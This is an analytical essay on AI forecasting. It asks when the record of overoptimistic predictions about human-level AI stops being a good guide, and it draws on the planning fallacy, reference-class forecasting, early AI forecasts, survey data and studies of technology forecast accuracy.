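# When a history of overoptimistic AI predictions stops being a good guide to forecasting

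## The argument from past overoptimism

Some of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), who started out in the 1950s, expected that within a few decades they would build machines that could do what otherwise takes human intelligence. Their successors made similar promises more than once and also missed the dates. Because earlier predictions came true late or not at all, forecasters who know this history often discount new ones for overoptimism, either by moving the predicted date later or by assigning a lower probability. How much weight the history deserves depends on what it is evidence of and whether the conditions that produced it still hold.

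The boldest predictions concern human-level machine intelligence, which surveys of AI researchers define as machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a familiar opinion that today's projections are probably too optimistic because the field over-hyped itself before.

1. AI's practitioners have repeatedly predicted too much, too soon.
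2. Today's predictions come from the same kind of source.
3. So a forecaster should move today's predictions later, or give them less credence.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) supports the first premise. It describes a cycle of "AI springs", when apparent breakthroughs bring confident promises and heavy investment, and "AI winters", when progress stalls and funding disappears. People in the field have used this pattern to predict downturns correctly. In 1984, during a boom, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that expectations were perhaps too high and that funding might collapse, which it did about five years later.

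The second premise rests partly on incentives. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the firms investing most in AI often have the shortest timelines, so their spending and forecasts reinforce each other and do not count as independent confirmation.

The history of technology in general is not enough to support the argument, because it contains errors in both directions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cites experts who declared flight and spaceflight impossible, and others who thought hydrogen cars, moon bases and cures for cancer were imminent. The deciding evidence for a sceptic is the record of AI in particular, where enthusiasts promised self-driving cars in 1958 and again in 2016.

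### The planning fallacy and the outside view

Psychologists had found the same error in more ordinary projects. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have missed many earlier schedules. They called this the planning fallacy and attributed it to planners' focus on the parts of the job at hand. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good enough. Each mishap is unlikely, so the plan looks safe. But if ten independent things can each go wrong with a probability of 10%, the chance that all ten go right is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

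The inside view is forecasting from the details of the case at hand, while the outside view starts from the record of similar past cases. Those past cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often something has happened among them. (The 1977 report called the two approaches "internal" and "external". In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Dan Lovallo recalls coming up with the current names with Kahneman around 1993.) In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed overoptimistic forecasts on the inside view, which bases predictions on plans and scenarios and neglects past statistics.

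The best-known illustration comes from Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a textbook on decision making for Israeli schools. After a year of work, the members privately wrote down how much longer they needed, and their answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Minutes earlier, Fox had given an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's, because he had not connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for his own. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke, and argues for it on the general ground that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

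Experiments give firmer support, but they also show that overoptimistic forecasts can be informative, which matters for AI. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third met their own date. Fewer than half met even the date they gave for the case where everything went as badly as possible. Yet predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to need longer tended to need longer. Ignoring the forecasts would have discarded most of the information in them, so the sensible correction was to move them later. In another of the paper's experiments, observers' forecasts of other people's completion times were too late, so it is evidently possible to discount other people's promises too much.

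Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to correct forecasts that are too extreme given how little the forecaster can know. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, novels of its kind sell 4,000 on average, and the editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. A rough measure of predictability is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast moves 60% of the way from the average to the editor's estimate, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. An editor who picked the better seller only half the time should forecast 4,000 for every novel of this kind.

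Adding three weeks to every student's date corrects forecasts that are consistently too early, whereas the editor's hunch is unreliable and should be trusted less. The conclusion of the argument about AI ("later, or with less credence") covers both corrections, so a forecaster who uses it ought to know which one the record supports.

### Reference-class forecasting in practice

The outside view became an official procedure in construction. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that the costs of rail projects exceeded their forecasts by 44.7% on average and those of roads by 20.4%, and that cost forecasts had not improved in seventy years. Honest error from poor data should scatter on both sides of zero and shrink as methods get better. These errors did neither. Flyvbjerg attributes them to optimism bias, which is sincere, and to strategic misrepresentation,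 in which promoters shade the numbers on purpose to win approval. Reference-class forecasting works against both, because it bypasses the promoter's reasoning altogether. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The reference class for British roads held 172 completed projects, 80% of which overran their budgets by no more than 32%. A planner with a £100 million estimate who will accept only a 20% risk of overrunning should therefore budget £132 million, while one who will accept a 50% risk needs £115 million. A team may use a smaller uplift only if it has evidence that it estimates costs significantly better than its predecessors did, and confidence in its own plan does not count.

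The discount for overoptimism comes from a respectable practice in project planning, where planners add an uplift to cost estimates because similar projects have run over budget. An AI researcher who says that the old promises failed but that this time is different is like a road builder who asks for an estimate to be exempt from the uplift.

The resemblance has limits, and the people who devised these methods named several of them. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes that have no precedent, and that good reference classes are harder to find for new technologies. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant data on past outcomes. Forecasters can compare a new road with 172 finished ones, but they have no finished case of human-level AI. The usual way around this is to compare a different quantity. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this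 for novel products, where percentage overruns are easier to compare than costs. For AI, this means asking how late predictions of this kind run instead of when it will arrive.

They also answered the complaint that their method almost never predicts anything exceptional. They replied that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting many others. This is a good reply for a publisher forecasting sales of hundreds of novels, where the errors can average out, but it is weaker when a forecast concerns one very large event.

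### Who forecasts, and how to score them

Superforecasters commonly start from a base rate. They are people whose past forecasts, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions, ranked among the most accurate in tournaments. Domain experts are forecasters chosen for their knowledge of the subject, not their forecasting record. When the two groups disagree about AI, it is often over how far to trust the outside view.

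Tournaments commonly compare forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to one event and 10% to another, and both happen. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.9, which square to 0.04 and 0.81 and average to 0.425. That is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% forecast. Forecasters who heavily discount predictions of AI progress because past ones were overoptimistic will likewise score very well while the delays continue, but badly on the events they called very unlikely when the delays stop.

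### Deep learning and what it means that it scaled

Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, lets a computer do a task without anyone writing down the rules. The program is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. In training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The "expert systems" of the 1980s instead used rules that people wrote by hand. Mitchell explains that these systems failed in unfamiliar situations because human experts rely on common sense that they never put into words.

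Neural networks had existed for decades and had done well mainly on small problems. Around 2010, with large datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods, they began to solve problems that no other method had solved. Deep learning scaled, meaning that the same basic method kept improving as developers enlarged the networks and supplied more data and computation. Researchers measured this improvement and described it with scaling laws, in which each doubling of an input removes a constant fraction of a model's error. If that fraction were 5% (an invented figure), ten doublings would leave about 60% of the error. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which is at least two doublings a year. Scores also rose on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers test AI systems.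 On one broad exam of knowledge, they rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. How closely such measures track general intelligence remains unsettled.

### Three claims in one

The argument from past overoptimism combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others, but it treats the missed dates as evidence of a single tendency for AI to arrive later than predicted.

One is that the forecasters are biased. They expect too much of whatever they are working on, or they gain by promising it.

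Another explanation for the failed predictions is that the problem is hard. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, conceded at its fiftieth anniversary that "AI was harder than we thought", and Marvin Minsky, another founder, added that "easy things are hard". Mitchell's examples of these easy things are making sense of a scene, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement. Even an unbiased forecaster could have missed this difficulty in 1960, when nobody had yet tried to automate such tasks.

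The remaining claim is that the process producing progress is unchanged, so the field still advances at roughly its old pace. People rarely state this claim, perhaps because it does not feel like an assumption. Mitchell did state it in mid-2021, when deep learning was already well established, judging that the cycle of springs and winters was likely to continue. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) asked whether, after nearly ten years of hype, a new winter was coming.

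Only this last claim fails in a regime change, a lasting change in the process that produces outcomes, after which old base rates mislead. Statisticians call this a structural break. An invented example shows how the other two claims can still hold. Suppose a goal needs 100 units of work, forecasters habitually count only 50 of them, and the field completes 2 units a year. The forecasters predict 25 years, but the goal takes 50. A sceptic who has watched several such predictions learns to double them and is right every time. Now suppose the pace rises to 10 units a year. The goal is as hard as before and the forecasters still miss half the work, but the true wait is 10 years. Forecasters who assume the old pace predict 25 years, which is 15 too many, and the sceptic doubles that to 50, which is 40 too many.

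If the forecasters notice the new pace, however, they say 5 years, and doubling gives the correct answer of 10. The old waiting times no longer apply once the pace changes, but a correction for bias can still work if the forecast it corrects already accounts for the new pace.

The missed dates are weak evidence about whether such a change has happened. To update the odds, a forecaster multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The failures of the 1960s and 1980s are equally probable whether the process changed around 2010 or never changed, so their likelihood ratio on that question is 1 and they do not change the odds. They do affect where the odds should start. Each earlier AI spring looked like a real change to many of the people in it, which is a reason to start with a low probability that the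 latest one is different. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, saw the opposite danger in 1963. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that forecasters prophesy from past trends and so cannot foresee "the great and sudden mutations in scientific evolution".

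## Checking what earlier AI predictions said

Past failures affect the odds a forecaster should start from, so it matters how many there were and what people predicted. To count a prediction as a failure, a forecaster needs its original wording, its date, a deadline and a clear outcome. It also helps to know why people remember the prediction, because writers like to repeat forecasts that were bold and wrong, and these famous quotations can make a field look bolder than it was.

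### The best-known forecasts

Muehlhauser traced many early forecasts to their original publications. The table lists the most quoted ones about general intelligence and one about chess.

| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Machines will handle the full range of problems that people do | None | Impossible to score |
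| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" | Too hedged to score; Minsky died in 2016 |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far beyond any human intellect, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
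| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | One generation, so roughly 1997 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | The same machine as in 1965 | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, wrote the 1957 speech together and Simon delivered it. The Conversable Economist blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four of their ten-year predictions. They predicted that a computer would win at chess, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction is the easiest to score, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the speech instead of ten. The music prediction is harder because Simon told the same audience that a computer in Illinois was already composing and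 that a competent judge found the result interesting. The sentence people remember, about machines matching the whole range of the human mind, has no date except "in a visible future", so nobody can say in which year it failed. Muehlhauser takes the phrase to mean the next few decades, which seems right given the rest of the speech.

Simon's 1960 forecast does have a date, and it failed. Writers often quote it as a prediction of human-level AI, but Muehlhauser doubts that it was one. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. However, comparative advantage concerns what each party does relatively best, so people could keep those jobs even if machines were better at all of them. Simon may have meant something weaker than today's definition of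 human-level machine intelligence, which also requires machines to be cheaper, but the machines of 1980 fell far short of the weaker version too.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, accounts for four of the nine rows. His 1959 estimate was twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years and a central date of 1979. By 1970, eleven years after that estimate, his central date was fifteen years later, at 1994, though part of the shift may reflect the more powerful machine he then had in mind. Counting each of his statements separately treats one man's changing opinion as four failed predictions.

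### The quotation that Minsky denied

The table omits the boldest forecast of the period. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Darrach added that many other researchers found this timetable a little wishful and commonly asked for fifteen years.

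Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project, said that Darrach had invented other quotations too, and had described demonstrations that never took place because the team was changing computers. The article also contains plain errors. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months with the right equipment, but according to a later history it could barely get down a straight corridor.

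Minsky may have said something like what Darrach reported, perhaps as a provocation. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and told him to use one only if Minsky would repeat it three times.

A careful forecaster should leave the quotation out, which loses little because Minsky made a similar prediction in print in 1967, with a longer deadline. Minsky later recalled that around 1970 he actually agreed with McCarthy that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no evidence that Minsky endorsed that estimate before 1981, and it fits badly with what Minsky wrote in 1967. By 1972 McCarthy himself was giving a range of five to five hundred years, which is nearly useless as a forecast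 because nobody can prove it too optimistic before 2472.

### What other computer scientists expected

The earliest known survey of the field suggests that its famous optimists were not typical. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that (figures are rounded). Nearly three quarters therefore rejected a timetable like the one Simon had offered in 1960, and the largest group did not expect such machines until after 2022.

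The poll has weaknesses. Michie described the method in a single sentence and gave the results only as a graph. The numbers come from a table that Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) printed in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, where they themselves called machines "still remote" from human thought. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to this question and puts the median at 50 years, later than in almost all surveys since. But she notes that there were apparently only five options, so respondents who privately expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be 20 + 30 × (50 − 27)/32, or about 42 years.

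Second-hand summaries can also mislead in the cautious direction. AI Impacts, in *Michie Survey*, wrote that almost all the participants expected to wait over twenty years, which does not fit with 27% expecting success within twenty. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies AI forecasts, and Grace wrote for it.)

The dates given by the first two groups have passed, so about 37 of the 63 respondents were too optimistic. The others may still be right. That many errors is a poor result for the field, but it does not show that researchers always promised success within twenty years.

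People who make public forecasts tend to have something exciting to announce. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with later surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, although the gap varied a great deal. In one group of AI researchers, the median was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in a survey, but among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a survey median was two years earlier than the median in public statements. This selection bias probably affected the first forecasts too. All six public statements from before 1980 in AI Impacts' data put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median wait in the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary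 AI Predictions* compares these six with the 63 answers in the 1972 poll and gives the poll more weight.

Sceptics left fewer forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not discuss how soon human-level machines might arrive, and he suggests that sceptics had less reason to write about it. Some of their views survive because they argued with the optimists in person. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he had no expertise in computers, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was static. Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. (A 2015 Samsung phone is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.) He also offered to bet that the 704 could eventually read handwriting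 faster than a human. Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

Shannon spoke at the same event and described himself as only slightly closer to the optimists than Pierce was. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would require a different type of computer. Groups of its components would perform a function together, and no single part would have an easily described job, which is a fair description of a neural network. He warned that designing such a computer might be very difficult, and in 1963 he wrote that he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, unless neurophysiology produced a breakthrough.

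### Two waves of hype about different things

Muehlhauser concluded that hype about general intelligence peaked between 1956 and 1973. It came partly from early researchers' belief that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, which led them to see progress in chess as progress toward general intelligence. Historians disagree about when optimism faded. Some date the first AI winter to about 1973, when American and British funding fell, while Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls 1975 to 1985 the field's "boomtimes". But Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had seen how hard it would be to build general intelligence.

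Michie's 1973 article is a good example of the change. He called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" in machine translation. He also explained why robotics had proved so difficult. People have practised moving about and handling objects all their lives, he argued, so they are all grandmasters at it and mistake the skill for a simple one.

The boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which companies bought for narrow tasks. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The evidence on whether people also expected human-level AI soon is mixed, as Muehlhauser admits. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers in 1981. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough, but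 it ended with a prediction of many more years of work. The small number of published dates for human-level AI is more telling. The collection Muehlhauser used has only three such forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power, and they had little to do with expert systems.

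Counting the collapse of the 1980s AI boom as a second failure to deliver human-level AI assumes a promise that few experts made. The collapse is better evidence of how investors and companies overestimate new products.

### The collection behind the statistics

Researchers working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then called the Singularity Institute, searched the literature for predictions about AI and found 257. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint wherever the forecaster gave a range. They reported three findings that sceptics of AI forecasts could use:

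- Predictions clustered at 16 to 25 years ahead. This range held 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones (39%).
- Experts and non-experts produced almost the same pattern.
- The 15 predictions that had already failed also looked much like the rest, so current forecasts probably shared their errors.

They rejected a different accusation, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

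Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor predictions. Experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, but people who forecast human-level AI get almost no such feedback. They also can't tell how many new insights it will require. Armstrong and Sotala compared this to asking when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem for which mathematicians seldom predicted a date. This argument supports wide uncertainty in both directions, whereas correcting for overoptimism only moves the forecast later.

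The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction. One possible entry, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. As a result, Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

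Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's actual field. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, but forecasts from the people most enthusiastic about AGI still cluster in that range, while those from other AI researchers do so much less. A forecaster who wants to correct for overoptimism should discount each group's predictions by a different amount.

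The argument from the 15 failed predictions is also flawed because, as AI Impacts pointed out, the predictions that have had time to fail are disproportionately short-range ones. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three of the ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half the failures but only a third of the total, even though forecasting habits never changed. So if real forecasting habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should have had shorter timelines than the full set. They resembled the full set instead, which suggests, if anything, that habits had changed.

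Comparing predictions made before and after 2000 is more useful, and it gives the sceptic some support. AI Impacts found that the two groups predicted similar waits, and their distributions differed by at most about 15 percentage points. People who keep predicting the same wait as the decades pass may not be responding to developments in the field. But this is not conclusive, because a reasonable forecaster can also keep pushing the date back as years pass without success.

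The collection needed cleaning; the 1972 poll, for example, appeared in it twice. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results that had been entered as single predictions, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and some statements that were not about general AI. These removals, along with a few additions, reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65.

Even the 65 forecasts come from a small circle. Muehlhauser sorted them into 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75, but the 29 is probably a slip for 19, because he also wrote that the first three groups made up about 70% of the collection, and 46 out of 65 is 71%. The searchers had ties to the people whose forecasts they found.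 One of the 1990s futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI, which also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser thought that searchers from another network, such as academic machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern in these.

### A sceptic who gave reasons

In 1965, when AI had hardly any record of failure, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He argued that people rely on a vague background sense of what matters in a situation and on a tolerance for ambiguity, and that programmers could not turn either into explicit rules. He concluded that early successes on simple problems were a poor guide to how the same methods would do on hard ones. Muehlhauser,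 who had expected to dislike the report, judged that Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, "for roughly the right reasons", and that researchers in the field hardly answered him and often misrepresented him when they did. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Dreyfus's critique in detail as one of five famous predictions.

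Not every early sceptic argued as well as Dreyfus. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube claimed that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's rules out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system of a certain power leaves some truths unprovable. Muehlhauser replies that human brains are intelligent without breaking the theorem, so machines should be able to be intelligent too. If Taube and Dreyfus had both bet against human-level AI by 1985, both would have won, and their records would not have shown whose argument was better.

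Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but he meant one programmed with the symbolic techniques of his day. His objection is much weaker against deep learning, which needs no hand-written rules. A forecaster who had adopted his reasons in 1965, rather than only remembering that the optimists had been wrong, would have known what kind of change in methods should prompt a second look.

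Judging these predictions at the time was harder than it looks in hindsight. Muehlhauser guessed that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours in the 1960s, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. He thought that with more than 40 hours, he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

### How many independent failures there are

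Forecasts that share a source of error carry less information than the same number of independent forecasts, so Armstrong and Sotala's 15 failed predictions amount to fewer than 15 separate tests of AI forecasting. If every pair among *n* forecasts has errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, 15 forecasts are equivalent to 15/8, or about 1.9, independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about 3.9.

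The higher correlation is more plausible for the early forecasts. Simon, Minsky and their colleagues knew one another's work, drew on the same few demonstrations and expected much the same methods to succeed. In 1961 Minsky cited Simon's agreement to support his own optimism. The about 37 respondents who were too early in the 1972 poll provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because they answered one question at one time with much the same information. Most later forecasts could not yet have failed, because the statements made since 2000 in the cleaned collection have a median predicted date of 2042.

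The record of predictions about human-level machine intelligence before deep learning contains roughly one independent failure, by a generation of researchers who expected too much of hand-written programs. Expert systems count as a second failure only for someone forecasting whether AI products will live up to their publicity.

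## Choosing which past cases to compare with

One independent failure is too little for a base rate, so a forecaster has to look for more cases. Human-level AI resembles many things people have tried to forecast, and those forecasts have erred in both directions. Early AI researchers expected success too soon, whereas energy agencies expected solar power to grow far more slowly than it did.

### One case, many classes

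Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn, a nineteenth-century English logician, illustrated it with a made-up medical example in which nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira become less healthy, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis improve there. Both statistics can be true, and neither settles whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go.

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In Venn's example, that class is English tuberculosis patients in Madeira, if there are records of enough of them. But the rule sets no minimum number, and each added detail about the patient shrinks the class until he is its only member. For human-level AI, the narrowest class contains no past cases.

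Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem of choosing which past cases to compare with affects all the main accounts of probability, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief, and not just the view that it is a frequency. He thinks part of the problem disappears if every probability is understood as relative to some class or condition, but concedes that people still have to decide which one to act on. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, show that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

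Forecasters of AI have at least four plausible classes:

| Class | What happened in past cases | What it implies for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions by AI researchers | The early dates passed without success, and most later ones are still open | Move predicted dates later |
| Technology forecasts in general | In most studies, a third to a half came true | Doubt any single forecast, without assuming that the error is always delay |
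| Measured performance trends | Most continued, with errors that grew over time | Extend the current trend, with a wide margin |
| Past transformative technologies | Very few cases, each followed by much faster growth | Unlikely in any given year, but very large if it happens |

Past predictions by AI researchers match the subject most closely but provide the fewest independent cases. Adding predictions about driverless cars, which also arrived later than promised, would lengthen the list, but it would mix predictions about products with predictions about general intelligence.

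### How other technology forecasts turned out

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The experts judged about 45% of them accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

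About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. Albright argues that computing forecasts did better because the underlying technologies were already improving steadily in 1967, so forecasters had trends to follow. According to *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), projecting the past pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

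Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which would make them very overconfident. If they had given every item a probability of 90%, their Brier score (lower is better) would have been 0.45, while a sceptic who knew the overall success rate and gave every item 45% would have scored 0.25. On computers and communication, the sceptic would have scored 0.28 and Kahn and Wiener 0.17. Lowering every probability to 45% would therefore have improved their forecasts overall but made the computing ones worse.

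*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed 300 forecasts by nine attributes. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Expert opinion was better for predicting whether something would happen than when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, and the data did not explain why.

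Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). It checked 435 forecasts on subjects from population to spaceflight. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval, so an event that someone in 1990 predicted for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert opinion only 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. Among these long-range forecasts, a longer horizon made no clear difference to the success rate.

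Both studies found that predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. But Mullins measured the error in years between the predicted date and the date when the event happened, which left out events that never happened, such as human hibernation. This excluded some of the most overoptimistic forecasts. The balance between early and late errors therefore holds only for events that did happen, and doesn't show that technology forecasts need no discount for overoptimism.

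Predicting that nothing will change is not a safe alternative. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions from that period had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change, and specialists in a field did no better than other people. The history of computers shows that opinion can err in either direction. Schnaars and Carvalho, in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, concluded that experts failed to foresee the importance of computers before 1950. Expectations soared after that, but sales soared too.

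These studies deserve less trust than their percentages suggest. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from such collections of forecasts. Many forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. There is also usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so a field can look predictable because people asked easy questions about it, such as whether businesses would use computers more, when that use was already spreading in 1967.

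Still, more than one study has found that forecasts about computing are more accurate than other technology forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, put the average accuracy of 1990s forecasts for 2020 at 0.76 and found that forecasts of information technologies were significantly more accurate than those of physical ones. AI is an information technology, but its promoters have a worse record than forecasters of computing in general. The failure rate therefore depends on which forecasts are counted, and a sceptic who cites the rate for all technology forecasts is including those about hibernation and undersea colonies.

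### Extending a measured trend

A forecaster can ignore predictions and use measurements instead. Two well-known rules describe how the cost of a technology falls. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which an aeronautical engineer proposed in 1936, they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Forecasters call the line relating cost to total production an experience curve.

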